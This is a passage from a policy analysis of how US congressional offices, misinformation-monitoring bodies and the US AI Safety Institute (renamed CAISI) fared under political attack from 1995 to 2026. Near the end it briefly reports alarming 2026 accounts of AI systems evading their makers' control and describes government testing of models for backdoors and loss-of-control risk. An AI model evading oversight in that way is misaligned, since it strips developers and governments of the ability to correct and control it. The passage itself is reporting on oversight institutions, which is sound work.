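Sources disagree about whose idea the GAO cut was. The Congressional Research Service credits Charles Bowsher, the Comptroller General and head of the GAO, with proposing a 25 per cent reduction over two years. A GAO official told a House subcommittee that Congress had directed the cut (GAO, 1996). The Congressional Record helps to reconcile these accounts. In it, a senator explained that the Republican conference had resolved earlier in 1995 to cut the office by 25 per cent, and that the final bill reached the target in two steps. The GAO had offered in March to shrink to 3,975 staff by 1997, according to its *Congressional Oversight* (1995), but it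 ended up planning for about 3,500. It seems that Bowsher could not prevent the cut but negotiated its timetable.

Nearly 80 per cent of the GAO's money went to its staff, so the agency had to lose about 850 people in 14 months. By September 1995 it had paid 393 of them to leave. In November it closed its field offices in New York, Cincinnati and Detroit, eliminating 143 jobs, and by June 1996 it was laying off another 143 people, mainly support staff. Others retired, resigned or moved to other agencies with their work. The GAO had already been shrinking since 1992, when it had about 5,300 staff.

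The GAO's staff never grew back. Brookings counted 2,989 GAO staff in 2015, against 4,905 in 1975, although the agency's responsibilities had stayed roughly the same. The CRS also shrank, but more gradually, from 746 staff in 1995 to 609 in 2015. By the five-part test of survival, the GAO of the 1990s kept its existence, its independence and its right to publish, but lost a large part of its money and staff.

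The CBO's small rise was probably due to the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, which the new Republican majority passed in March 1995. The act required the office to estimate what federal bills would cost state governments and private firms, so the majority was giving the CBO more work while it prepared to close the OTA.

The CRS nearly became larger. The House had allowed it $75.1 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations, 1996* (1995), including an extra $15 million for Houghton's smaller OTA. The extra money was dropped along with his plan.

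### Four explanations tested

The GAO reported $19 billion in measurable savings from its work in fiscal 1994, or about $43 for every dollar Congress spent on it. GAO's *Fiscal Year 1998 Budget Estimates for the U.S. General Accounting Office* (1997) claimed another $17 billion for 1996, the year the cuts began. Yet the GAO took the deepest cut of the three surviving offices, while the CRS, which had no measurable savings to report, was barely cut.

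The OTA's defenders also had figures for the money it saved. Graves and Schuman's *Fact Sheet* (2019) credits one OTA study of the Social Security Administration's computer plans with saving $368 million, and values the office's warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal scheme to develop substitutes for oil, at $60 billion or more. These sums are generous, since Congress had several reasons to drop that scheme, but even a small fraction of them would have paid for the office. It closed anyway, which makes this the weakest of the four explanations.

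Jayson's view that working mostly in private kept the CRS out of trouble fits the service's even treatment in 1995. But the CBO publishes its estimates, some of which cause bills to fail, and it received the largest percentage increase. The GAO also published most of its work and survived. Privacy is therefore not necessary for survival, though it may reduce quarrels.

An office that works privately for its clients also finds it hard to refuse them. In 2012, after Republican senators objected, the CRS withdrew a report that had found little link between top tax rates and economic growth, then reissued it some months later. Congress made the CRS's work less private in 2018 by ordering it to put its general reports online, but memoranda written for a single member stay confidential.

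The CBO's role in the budget process explains its survival very well. In November 1995, the Republican majority that had closed the OTA was fighting President Clinton over how to balance the budget, and part of the government shut down. Republican leaders relied on the CBO in this fight, insisting that Clinton use its forecasts instead of the more optimistic ones from his own budget office. The agreement that ended the first shutdown named the CBO.

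A role in the budget process explains survival less well as a general rule. The CRS has no such role and has lasted since 1914, under different names. The GAO has had one since 1974, when Congress told it to report any money that a president unlawfully withholds. This role did not protect the GAO's budget in 1995, and since 2025 it has been the main reason for attacks on the office.

The offices that more members of Congress needed generally fared better. All 535 members can use the CRS, and first-term Republicans in 1995 could do so from their first week. Any member whose bill gets through committee needs the CBO. The GAO worked mostly for committee leaders, and many Republicans thought it served the Democrats. The OTA worked for even fewer people.

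This explanation fits best, but it infers dependence from who was entitled to request work. A count of each party's actual requests would be much better evidence. The explanation also leaves out size, since closing an office of more than 4,000 auditors would have been a major act of government whatever members thought of it.

The members who defended the OTA's closure did not have to argue that its work was bad. Graves and Schuman quote the Heritage Foundation's view that the office did "good work and useful work", and that ending it would still make it easier to abolish other government functions. Packard's argument that the GAO and the CRS could replace the OTA also worked in only one direction, since nobody could have proposed the reverse. (Congress later built a technology assessment team inside the GAO.)

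The comparison fairly clearly suggests that covering many subjects did not put an office at greater risk. The CRS and the GAO cover the widest range of subjects, and both outlived the OTA. The CRS, which has the wider range of the two, suffered less. Its range may even have helped it, since it can answer some question for every member of Congress. The comparison does not rule out a risk from having many functions. The GAO does more kinds of work than the other offices, including making recommendations and giving legal opinions, and it suffered the most of the offices that survived.

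### The CBO and a single number

A narrow mandate has not kept the CBO out of conflict. It studies one subject in a standard format and gives no advice, yet each of its worst conflicts has been about a single figure.

In March 2017 the CBO estimated that a House Republican bill to replace much of President Obama's health care law would leave 24 million more people without insurance by 2026. That summer some House Republicans proposed abolishing the division that writes the office's cost estimates, along with its 89 jobs. The House rejected the proposal 309 to 116.

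The next fight was over President Trump's main tax and spending bill of 2025. The CBO estimated in June that the version passed by the House would add about $2.4 trillion to federal deficits over ten years. Trump and his press secretary accused the office of partisanship, although its director, Phillip Swagel, was an economist who had worked in George W. Bush's Treasury.

Republican senators worked around the CBO's cost estimate without changing the office. The CBO normally compares a bill with what would happen under existing law. Many of the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire, so extending them counted as a cost. Senate leaders instead compared the bill with existing policy, treating the tax cuts as already permanent, which eliminated most of the estimated cost. The CBO published estimates on both bases and put the cost of the final law at $3.4 trillion by its usual method.

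The CBO kept all five parts of survival, but its finding counted for less because the people bound by it had changed the rule that gave it force. Changing such a rule is easier than abolishing an office, and the same approach can be used against any body whose findings matter only through a procedure.

The two episodes are also relevant to the idea that a body makes more enemies with each subject it covers. The CBO's single subject touches every expensive bill, including the one a president cares about most. A narrow remit protects a body only if powerful people can tolerate being contradicted on that subject. Security testing of AI models could fail that condition as easily as cost estimates do if a test result stood in the way of a product that a government wanted.

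The director's current term ends on 3 January 2027, as the new Congress begins. The leaders of the two chambers, not the president, appoint the next director.

### The Librarian's dismissal and the CRS

On 8 May 2025 President Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress. The White House complained about her diversity policies and about books it thought unsuitable for children, but did not mention the CRS, which is part of the Library.

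Hayden's dismissal still mattered to the CRS because the Librarian appoints its director. Trump named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian, but Library officials continued to treat Hayden's deputy, Robert Newlen, as the acting head. If Blanche had taken charge, a senior member of the administration would have overseen the staff who receive confidential questions from members of Congress, including many about the administration.

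Members saw the danger to the Library's records. In June 2025, the House Appropriations Committee held a recorded vote on an amendment to stop the Library from sharing data with DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Fiscal Year 2026 Legislative Branch Full Committee Markup Roll Call Votes*. The committee's bill would have cut the Library's funding by about 10 per cent, while the Senate's version held it at $852.2 million, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025).

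The CRS was still publishing reports in 2026, including some on the fights over Congress's own budget, and its remit had not changed. The episode showed a weakness in its design that had gone unnoticed while presidents left the Library alone. A president who appoints the Librarian, and claims the power to dismiss them, has leverage over an office that exists to serve Congress.

### The GAO and the withheld money

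The GAO has had the hardest time of the three since 2025 because a small part of its work is judging whether a president has broken the Impoundment Control Act. It has repeatedly found that the Trump administration did, most recently over the health research agency. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the GAO found the cancellation of $810 million without Congress's approval illegal. Russell Vought, the president's budget director, replied that the office had become "hyper partisan". The administration also argues that the GAO has no authority over the executive because it belongs to the legislature.

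House Republicans sided with the president against Congress's own auditor. In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted 6 to 4, along party lines, to cut the GAO's budget from $811.9 million to $415 million for fiscal 2026. Democrats called the cut retribution for the rulings, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). Dodaro warned that he would have to dismiss at least 2,200 people, or 63 per cent of the staff. The majority said it wanted to save money, but its summary, the House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025), also listed helping Congress "support President Trump's legislative priorities" as an aim.

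Section 121 of the bill would have prohibited the GAO from enforcing the Impoundment Control Act, the one power that had hurt the president. The bill would also have cut everything else the office did by half, but it did not list subjects to drop, as a majority worried about a sprawling remit would have done. Section 121 is therefore better evidence of the majority's motives than the budget figure.

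The Senate committee disagreed, voting 26 to 1 for a bill that kept the GAO's full $811.9 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The government partly shut down on 1 October 2025, when the fiscal year began without a budget. The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November kept the GAO's funding at $811.9 million, a cut only after adjusting for inflation.

In May 2026 the House committee tried again to cut the GAO's budget. It voted 34 to 28 for a fiscal 2027 bill that would give the agency $611.9 million, $200 million below the enacted level, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). The cut is about a quarter, the same share that Congress cut in the 1990s. House Appropriations Committee Democrats estimated in *Legislative Branch* that the bill would end more than 1,000 jobs, and they complained that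 it again weakened the checks on withheld funds.

By late 2026 the dispute over the GAO had shifted from its funding to its leadership. Dodaro's 15-year term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has run the office since as acting Comptroller General. A 1980 law requires a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three candidates to the president. The commission has not always agreed. After Bowsher's term ended in 1996, each party sent President Clinton its own list, and he chose David Walker, who was on both lists and on Clinton's own. The parties also submitted separate lists before Dodaro was appointed.

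This time Republican leaders skipped the commission. Krawzak (2026) reported in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* that committee staff asked some Democratic offices for names on a Wednesday afternoon in November 2026 and gave them until 8 the next morning. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, answered that Democrats had known of the vacancy for months. Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterms, so a nominee still unconfirmed in January would face a Senate they controlled.

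On 16 November Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management. Ueland had also worked for years in the Senate, including as Republican staff director of its budget committee. At his hearing three days later, he told senators, "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). The committee had advanced his nomination by 1 December. By then John Curtis of Utah, one of the few Republicans to express doubts, had accepted Ueland's promise of independence, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence'* (2026).

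Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a retiring Republican, had not. He kept Ueland out of the group of nominees the Senate planned to confirm in a single vote. On 4 December, Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026) reported that he had refused to let the Senate hurry the nomination through. That delays a vote but does not prevent one.

The president cannot dismiss a Comptroller General, and Congress can do so only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for a stated cause. The 15-year term was meant to let the holder outlast the appointing president. If the Senate confirms Ueland, these protections will apply to him too. The GAO could then keep its budget, staff and full remit while a former White House budget official decides what it finds about withheld money until about 2041.

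## The attacks on US government misinformation monitoring

The American bodies that monitored online misinformation mostly described their work as protection against Russia, China, Iran and other foreign adversaries. Between 2022 and 2025, politicians closed or emptied nearly all of them. Their fate is a direct test of whether a security mandate protects an expert body.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, and disinformation is false content spread on purpose. The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) describes malinformation as content that could be true but has been manipulated to change its context. A government that monitors malinformation may end up objecting to true statements, which made the term easy to attack.

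| Body | Legal basis | Work on false information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation Governance Board | Charter from the homeland security secretary, 2022 | Coordinating the department's work | Closed August 2022 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Act of Congress, 2018 | Passing reports of false election posts to platforms | Agency survives; election security work paused 2025 |
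| Global Engagement Center | Executive order, then act of Congress, 2016 | Exposing foreign propaganda | Law expired December 2024; successor closed April 2025 |
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | FBI director's decision, 2017 | Countering covert foreign influence | Disbanded February 2025 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | University research group, 2019 | Studying abuse of online platforms | Most staff gone by mid-2024 |
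| National Science Foundation (NSF) grants | Awards by an agency that Congress created in 1950 | University research | Many ended from April 2025 |

### The Disinformation Governance Board

The Department of Homeland Security announced the board in spring 2022 and planned for it to coordinate the department's work on disinformation aimed at the American population and infrastructure (CNN, 2022). The department had worked on disinformation for years, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Council Urges Mayorkas to End Embattled Disinformation Board*, it meant the board to provide guardrails for that work. But the name suggested an office that would decide what was true. Republicans attacked the board and the disinformation researcher who was to run it, and the department suspended the board in May.

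Besides Republicans, the board's critics included civil liberties advocates and current and former officials, who thought its mission was unclear and feared for free expression, according to Crime and Justice News' *Homeland Security Agency Cancels Disinformation Board*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story. In June the Republican senators Grassley and Hawley (2022) wrote to the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, that documents from whistleblowers contradicted his testimony. He had described the board as a working group on standards for protecting civil liberties, but they said the department had set it up to do much more.

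Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas closed the Disinformation Governance Board on 24 August 2022, after an advisory council found no need for it. He could do this without a vote in Congress because Congress had not created the board. He said the department would keep working on threats to the country's security, so the attack removed the office meant to set limits on that work but did not end the work itself. The board was created and closed under the same Democratic president, which shows that a body can lose its political support without a change of party in power.

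### What officials asked the platforms to do

Missouri and Louisiana sued the federal government in May 2022, and five social media users joined them in August: three doctors, the owner of a news website and a health care activist. They argued that officials had pressed platforms to remove lawful speech. The First Amendment protects many false statements, so an official can't order a company to delete a post just because it is false. The dispute was over when a request to remove a post becomes an order.

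The facts recounted in the Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) give the critics a good deal of support. During 2021 White House officials repeatedly pushed Facebook to suppress posts about vaccines. One official, annoyed that a post was still up, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection", and another wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". White House spokespeople also publicly raised the possibility of changing the antitrust laws and Section 230, which protects platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts. A company that depends on those laws could reasonably take this as a threat. Justice Samuel Alito thought so, and in a dissent joined by two other justices he called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional".

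The critics' case also involves the security agencies. Shortly before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms that Russia might hack and leak documents, and some companies then banned hacked material. When a newspaper published a story based on a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate, several platforms suppressed the story because they believed it came from a Russian operation. The laptop was real, so a warning about a foreign threat may have helped to hide a domestic news story a month before the election.

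Until mid-2022, CISA forwarded other people's reports of false election posts to the platforms, a practice it called switchboarding. It usually included a statement that it would take no action against a company, whatever the company decided.

Defenders reply that the platforms made their own decisions. Facebook had been removing false health claims since 2018, including some about a measles outbreak in Samoa. It announced wider COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began writing to it, and platforms told the White House several times that a post did not break their rules. Free Press, a media advocacy group, argued that the government should be able to give companies facts about foreign interference, elections and incitement to violence. The defense is stronger for CISA's forwarded reports than for the White House's messages.

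Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, sided with the plaintiffs in July 2023 and barred many officials from urging platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court narrowed his order and dropped the State Department from it. The court found that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably coerced the platforms, and that CISA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had encouraged them without coercing them.

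In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Since they wanted to stop future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of an official they had sued. They could not, partly because officials and platforms were communicating much less by the time the plaintiffs sued. The majority also said that many of Doughty's findings appeared clearly wrong. For example, he had cited a channel at Twitter as evidence of "censorship requests", but the request behind it concerned an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter.

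The justices did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment. The case went back to Doughty, and after January 2025 people who agreed with the plaintiffs led the agencies being sued. Two of the three doctors, Jayanta Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, withdrew from the suit because they had taken jobs in the government.

The two sides signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, and Particle News reported that Doughty approved it. The ten-year *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening to punish social media companies unless they suppress protected speech. It covers only the plaintiffs' own accounts, on five platforms, and a judge can enforce it only by ordering the agencies to withdraw a statement and declaring that statement void. The agencies may still send information to companies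 and call a post wrong. In a clause reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the parties agree that labels such as "misinformation" do not remove constitutional protection from speech.

Louisiana's attorney general celebrated the end of "Biden-era coercion tactics" in *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, while Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden ‘Settlement’ Is A Fake Victory* pointed out that the plaintiffs had lost in the Supreme Court. The settlement's text supports a modest reading, since it forbids threats, which many defenders of the monitoring bodies would also oppose, and leaves most of what CISA did lawful.

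### Subpoenas and the Stanford Internet Observatory

When Republicans won the House in 2022, they gained the power to issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents. A committee chair can issue one without proving that the recipient did anything wrong, and the recipient has to pay for lawyers either way.

The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had a staff of about eight, studied the abuse of social media. With the University of Washington, it ran the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about the 2020 and 2022 elections and reported some of them to platforms. Critics called the partnership a front for government censorship. Researchers at both universities and elsewhere then faced lawsuits, many subpoenas and online harassment, which led to millions of dollars in legal fees, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024). The observatory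 faced two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in NYU Stern's *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024).

By June 2024 its founding director had left and Stanford had not renewed the research director's contract. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that other staff were looking for jobs and that the group would do no more research on elections. The College Fix, however, reported that the staff would still study misinformation in the 2024 election. It also reported that Stanford denied closing the observatory "as a result of outside pressure" and blamed founding grants that would soon run out. Outside pressure and the end of the grants may both have contributed, since it is hard to raise money for a small group facing two lawsuits.

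No committee or court ordered the observatory to close. The president could not fire Stanford's staff and Congress did not control its budget, so the university's independence protected it from these usual methods of attack, but not from the cost of defending itself.

### The FBI task force, CISA and the Global Engagement Center

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14149, in which he accused the previous administration of suppressing speech "under the guise of combatting" misinformation and directed the attorney general to investigate. The order gave every department head the same reason for closing monitoring programs, though it closed none itself.

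Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force on 5 February, the day she became attorney general. NBC Connecticut found the order on the fourth page of one of 14 memos. The task force had worked against secret influence campaigns by China, Russia and other adversaries. Bondi wanted to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and end the risk of "further weaponization", according to a passage of the memo reproduced by FARA.us, a site about the law on foreign agents. In that passage, she gave no example of the task force abusing its powers. The memo also limited criminal charges against undeclared foreign agents to cases resembling traditional espionage.

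The first CISA staff put on leave had worked on false information. CyberScoop counted eight, including some who had moved to other jobs in the Department of Homeland Security. The number on leave soon reached 17, according to *US cyber agency puts election security staffers who worked with the states*, an Associated Press story published by iNFOnews. Ten of the 17 were specialists who helped state and local officials secure elections, and they worked in a different division from the misinformation team. The acting director also ordered a review of every post and programme related to election security since Trump's first term, CBS News reported. By April, two Democrats who oversaw elections, Padilla and Morelle (2025), had written to the agency three times. The agency had confirmed that all its election security work was paused, but it had not shown them the review.

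The president also targeted the agency's first director, Christopher Krebs, whom he had fired in 2020 after CISA declared that year's election secure. In an April 2025 memo, he accused Krebs of promoting censorship and of "falsely and baselessly" denying that the 2020 election was rigged. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site whose author is no relation, noted that the security firm where Christopher Krebs then worked faced a review of its employees' clearances. This shows future directors that an unwelcome finding may affect them even in their next job.

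The State Department's Global Engagement Center had the strongest legal protection of the security bodies whose main job was dealing with false information. Congress had written it into law in 2016, but with an expiry date. In December 2024 Congress did not extend the law, and the center shut down while Biden was still president, according to the Reuters report *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*, published by KSL. Because of the expiry date, the center's opponents only had to stop an extension, rather than repeal the law or win a budget vote.

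The department moved the remaining staff into an office for countering "foreign information manipulation and interference". Less than four months later, on 16 April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office and put its 40 employees on leave, a month after the department had dismissed about 80 contractors, according to The Independent's *Trump admin closes State Department office battling foreign disinformation*. He accused the office of spending money "to actively silence and censor the voices of Americans", as quoted in The Hill's *Rubio ends controversial State Department hub tracking foreign disinformation*. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the center "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025).

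The center's remit was foreign, but AP's *The State Department closes the office that flags disinformation* reports that it had at times named American websites and social media accounts it believed were amplifying misinformation. The critics had a point, though a smaller one than Rubio's words suggest. Even the appeals court that ruled against the FBI had removed the State Department from its order.

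### The research grants of the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university research and does not moderate content itself, but House Republicans argued that it was paying others to build tools to do so. On 6 February 2024, a House panel led by Jim Jordan of Ohio published a report on this funding and subpoenaed the agency's records, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). The investigators put the spending at nearly $40 million, including $13 million for three universities and a software company to develop artificial intelligence tools, The Washington Times (2024) reported. One of these tools was WiseDex, a University of Michigan project meant to help platforms enforce their rules. In a statement from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, Democrats on the House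 science committee accused Jordan of intimidating scientists and said their own committee had sole jurisdiction over the NSF.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), not Congress, ended the grants fourteen months later. On its priorities page, the agency cited the January executive order and announced that it would not support research "with the goal of combating" misinformation that "could be used" to infringe on Americans' speech (National Science Foundation, 2025). This test is very broad, since almost any finding about how rumours spread could be used that way. The agency alleged no fault in the work and accepted no appeals. In June 2025, a federal court in California ordered some of the terminated awards restored.

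One cancelled grant funded Marshall Van Alstyne's team at Boston University, which was studying how to encourage social media users to check the sources of their own posts. This work involved no government officials and no removal of posts. According to ThreatBeat, which summarised reporting by Nextgov, the first round ended about 430 grants worth $328 million, including some on deepfake detection and AI. The NSF still listed AI among its priorities at the time. Nearly two dozen of the cancelled projects dealt with disinformation, election security and other kinds of cyber protection, so misinformation research was a small part of a larger purge of subjects the administration disliked.

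### Why the security label gave little protection

The FBI task force and the Global Engagement Center had the kind of remit that advocates of narrow bodies recommend. They dealt with hostile foreign governments, and intelligence agencies agreed that the work was needed. The administration closed the task force and the center's successor within three months.

Foreign propaganda works by getting Americans to repeat it. An office that traces Russian rumours will sooner or later find an American website that published one, and many of the people who share it will sincerely believe it. Even if its remit covers only foreign actors, the office must then either leave these Americans out and report only part of what it found, or name them and so criticise citizens' speech.

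The 2024 election is the obvious rival explanation for the closures. It explains their timing, since Republicans had complained for years and most of the closures came after they took power. It is less helpful in explaining why the administration chose these bodies. The party effect that Lewis measured does not apply to the FBI task force or CISA, because both began during Trump's first term. His stated complaint about CISA was its position on the 2020 election, which fits Carpenter and Lewis's idea of a defection better than it fits simple hostility to the other party's creations.

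The security label still gave some protection. CISA kept its main job of defending computer networks, though it faced the prospect of steep cuts, and the consent decree preserves the government's power to investigate threats to national security. But the label could not protect work that the people in charge no longer regarded as security. The ten specialists who helped states protect their elections also lost out, which suggests that a divisive unit can endanger other units in the same agency.

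### How far the precedent reaches into AI monitoring

Only some ways of measuring AI's effects on society would bring a public body close to misinformation, the subject that led to the end of these offices.

| Subject | What researchers would record | Contact with lawful speech |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | How far people change their opinions after talking to a model | Direct, if the topics are political |
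| Accuracy | How often a model's answers are false | Direct, if the questions are disputed |
| Reliance | How often people follow a model's advice, and on what | Some, if the advice concerns news, health or voting |
| Work | Jobs, hours and pay by occupation | Almost none |
| Markets | Prices, market shares and access to computing power | Almost none |

Researchers who test a model's accuracy on politics have to decide which answers are false, which makes their work the nearest equivalent of the old misinformation work. In a persuasion study, they can report how far a model moved people on immigration, in whichever direction it argued, without judging the argument. The British government's decision to keep "bias or freedom of speech" out of its AI institute's remit avoids many of these judgements, whatever the motive for it.

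Labour and market measures escape this precedent, but they can still anger politicians, as the Bureau of Agricultural Economics' cotton forecasts did.

How a body uses its results may matter as much as what it studies. The Stanford researchers and CISA reported particular posts to companies that could delete them. An AI institute that tests models and privately tells developers what to fix has a similar relationship with industry. If the fault is political, a hostile politician could call the exchange censorship, a word the US commerce secretary has already used about earlier AI policy. A body that published only totals would be harder to accuse of censorship. But Van Alstyne's grant shows that staying out of removals gave no protection once an administration had decided to reject the whole subject.

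The consent decree binds three agencies, none of which is responsible for AI, and it allows them to share information as long as they make no threats. It would pose little risk to a statistical office that measured AI persuasion. Subpoenas, dismissals and cancelled grants are the greater danger, and none of them requires a court to find that anyone broke the law.

The clearest evidence that the precedent applies would be an attack on a body that had measured AI persuasion without contacting any company or naming any speaker. If critics called that work censorship, it would show that the subject alone is enough to provoke them. If they attacked only bodies that passed findings to developers, the precedent would apply more narrowly, and a public body could avoid the problem by publishing its results to everyone at once.

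Comparing grants within the NSF could help identify the cause of the 2025 purge. If the agency ended its projects on AI and political opinion but kept those on AI and wages, that would point to speech as the cause. If it ended both, general hostility to social research would be the more likely cause. If it kept both, the purge would look like a dispute over social media and the 2020 election that has little to do with AI.

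All the subpoenas described here came from Republicans, so they can't show whether Democrats would behave differently. Democrats take over the committees in January 2027. If a Democratic chair subpoenaed researchers over an unwelcome finding about AI and voters, that would be good evidence that research on this subject is at risk whichever party holds power.

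## The US AI institute after its change of name in 2025

In the first half of 2025 the Trump administration shut down most of the government's monitoring of misinformation, although officials had long presented that work as a security matter. It kept the US AI Safety Institute, even though by Lewis's figures a body founded under the other party and without a law of its own had poor odds of surviving. Advocates of narrow remits could explain its survival by the decision of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to confine it to security.

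### The tasks that Lutnick set

The institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick told an awards ceremony on 27 May 2025 that people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", and promised not to regulate. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement gave the body largely the same duties as before. On 3 June Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. It is unclear why he dropped "safety", but he doesn't seem to have thought that keeping the word would prevent the body from surviving.

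The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the institute's new tasks. The institute would sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American systems with those of adversaries, check adversaries' systems for malign foreign influence and backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider make a system misbehave), and track the adoption of foreign AI. It would also be AI companies' "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research.

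The word "demonstrable" excluded dangers that sceptics could still call speculation in 2025, above all loss of control. In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. A body that waits until a risk is demonstrable will tend to start work on it late. However, the words "such as" allowed the institute to add subjects, and in autumn 2026 NIST announced the institute's guidance on handling incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate models.

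The statement also does not mention labelling AI-generated content, discrimination or privacy, all of which the White House had assigned to the institute in 2023. As late as March 2024, its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said her plans included watermarking, which marks content so that people can tell synthetic from real, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

Lutnick reduced the institute's subjects but added to its functions. He told it to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Because these are tasks for a trade negotiator, a foreign regulator may now wonder whether the institute is promoting an American model when it finds the model secure.

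### Security testing under the old name

The institute had organised security testing across the government before Trump returned to office. On 20 November 2024 it announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, which it would chair. The first members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, came from:

- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence;
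- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including the cyber-security agency CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

They planned joint risk assessments and red-teaming on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military abilities. The examples Lutnick gave seven months later covered fewer security subjects.

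Kelly's slides had put national security first months before the election. The announcement came two weeks after Trump's victory, so officials may also have been showing the next administration how useful they could be. Lutnick's change therefore kept national security, the institute's main subject, and removed the others. Some advocates, including MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed it as the old mission under a new name.

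The institute is weaker evidence that narrowing a mandate helps a body survive, because it had done little work on the subjects it gave up. A body that had done substantial work on bias, jobs and elections, then dropped those subjects under pressure, would be a better test.

Security work did bring cooperation from agencies that hold secret knowledge, an advantage its defenders expect. The taskforce survived the change of president and by May 2026 had participants from more than ten agencies. That month the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The institute had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release, so in spring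 2026 the institute had access to models from most of the leading American developers.

### The bill to put the institute into law

The institute has done best on the legal side of survival. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish it by law, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the bill's sponsorship as bipartisan, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Unanimous committee support is unusual for a body created under the previous president, who was from the other party.

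At the same meeting, the committee considered a bill to improve how NIST measures the energy and water that data centers use. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned an amendment to let NIST study the effects on surrounding communities. She told her colleagues that the majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she offered it, though she was unsure whether the threat came from the chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, or from staff. Babin replied that he encouraged debate but that nobody should assume an amendment would be considered. Rivas did not offer it. This is one member's account of one amendment, but it fits the argument for narrow remits, since members agreed to measure energy and water use while a proposal to study the effects on communities put the bill at risk.

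The bill would protect the institute less than the vote suggests. Under the 16 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the commerce secretary would appoint the director through the head of NIST. The director would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The law would also expire after five years, the same weakness that opponents of the Global Engagement Center had used.

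The draft also allows the director to publish evaluations but does not require it, and the director must consult AI developers before issuing any standards or guidance. Information that a company provides would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the institute could make it public only with the company's consent. A cautious lawyer might apply that rule to the results of tests that rely on private access granted by a company. The institute would not need to ask the developer before testing a Chinese model that anyone can download, so over time it might publish a good deal about foreign models and little about American ones.

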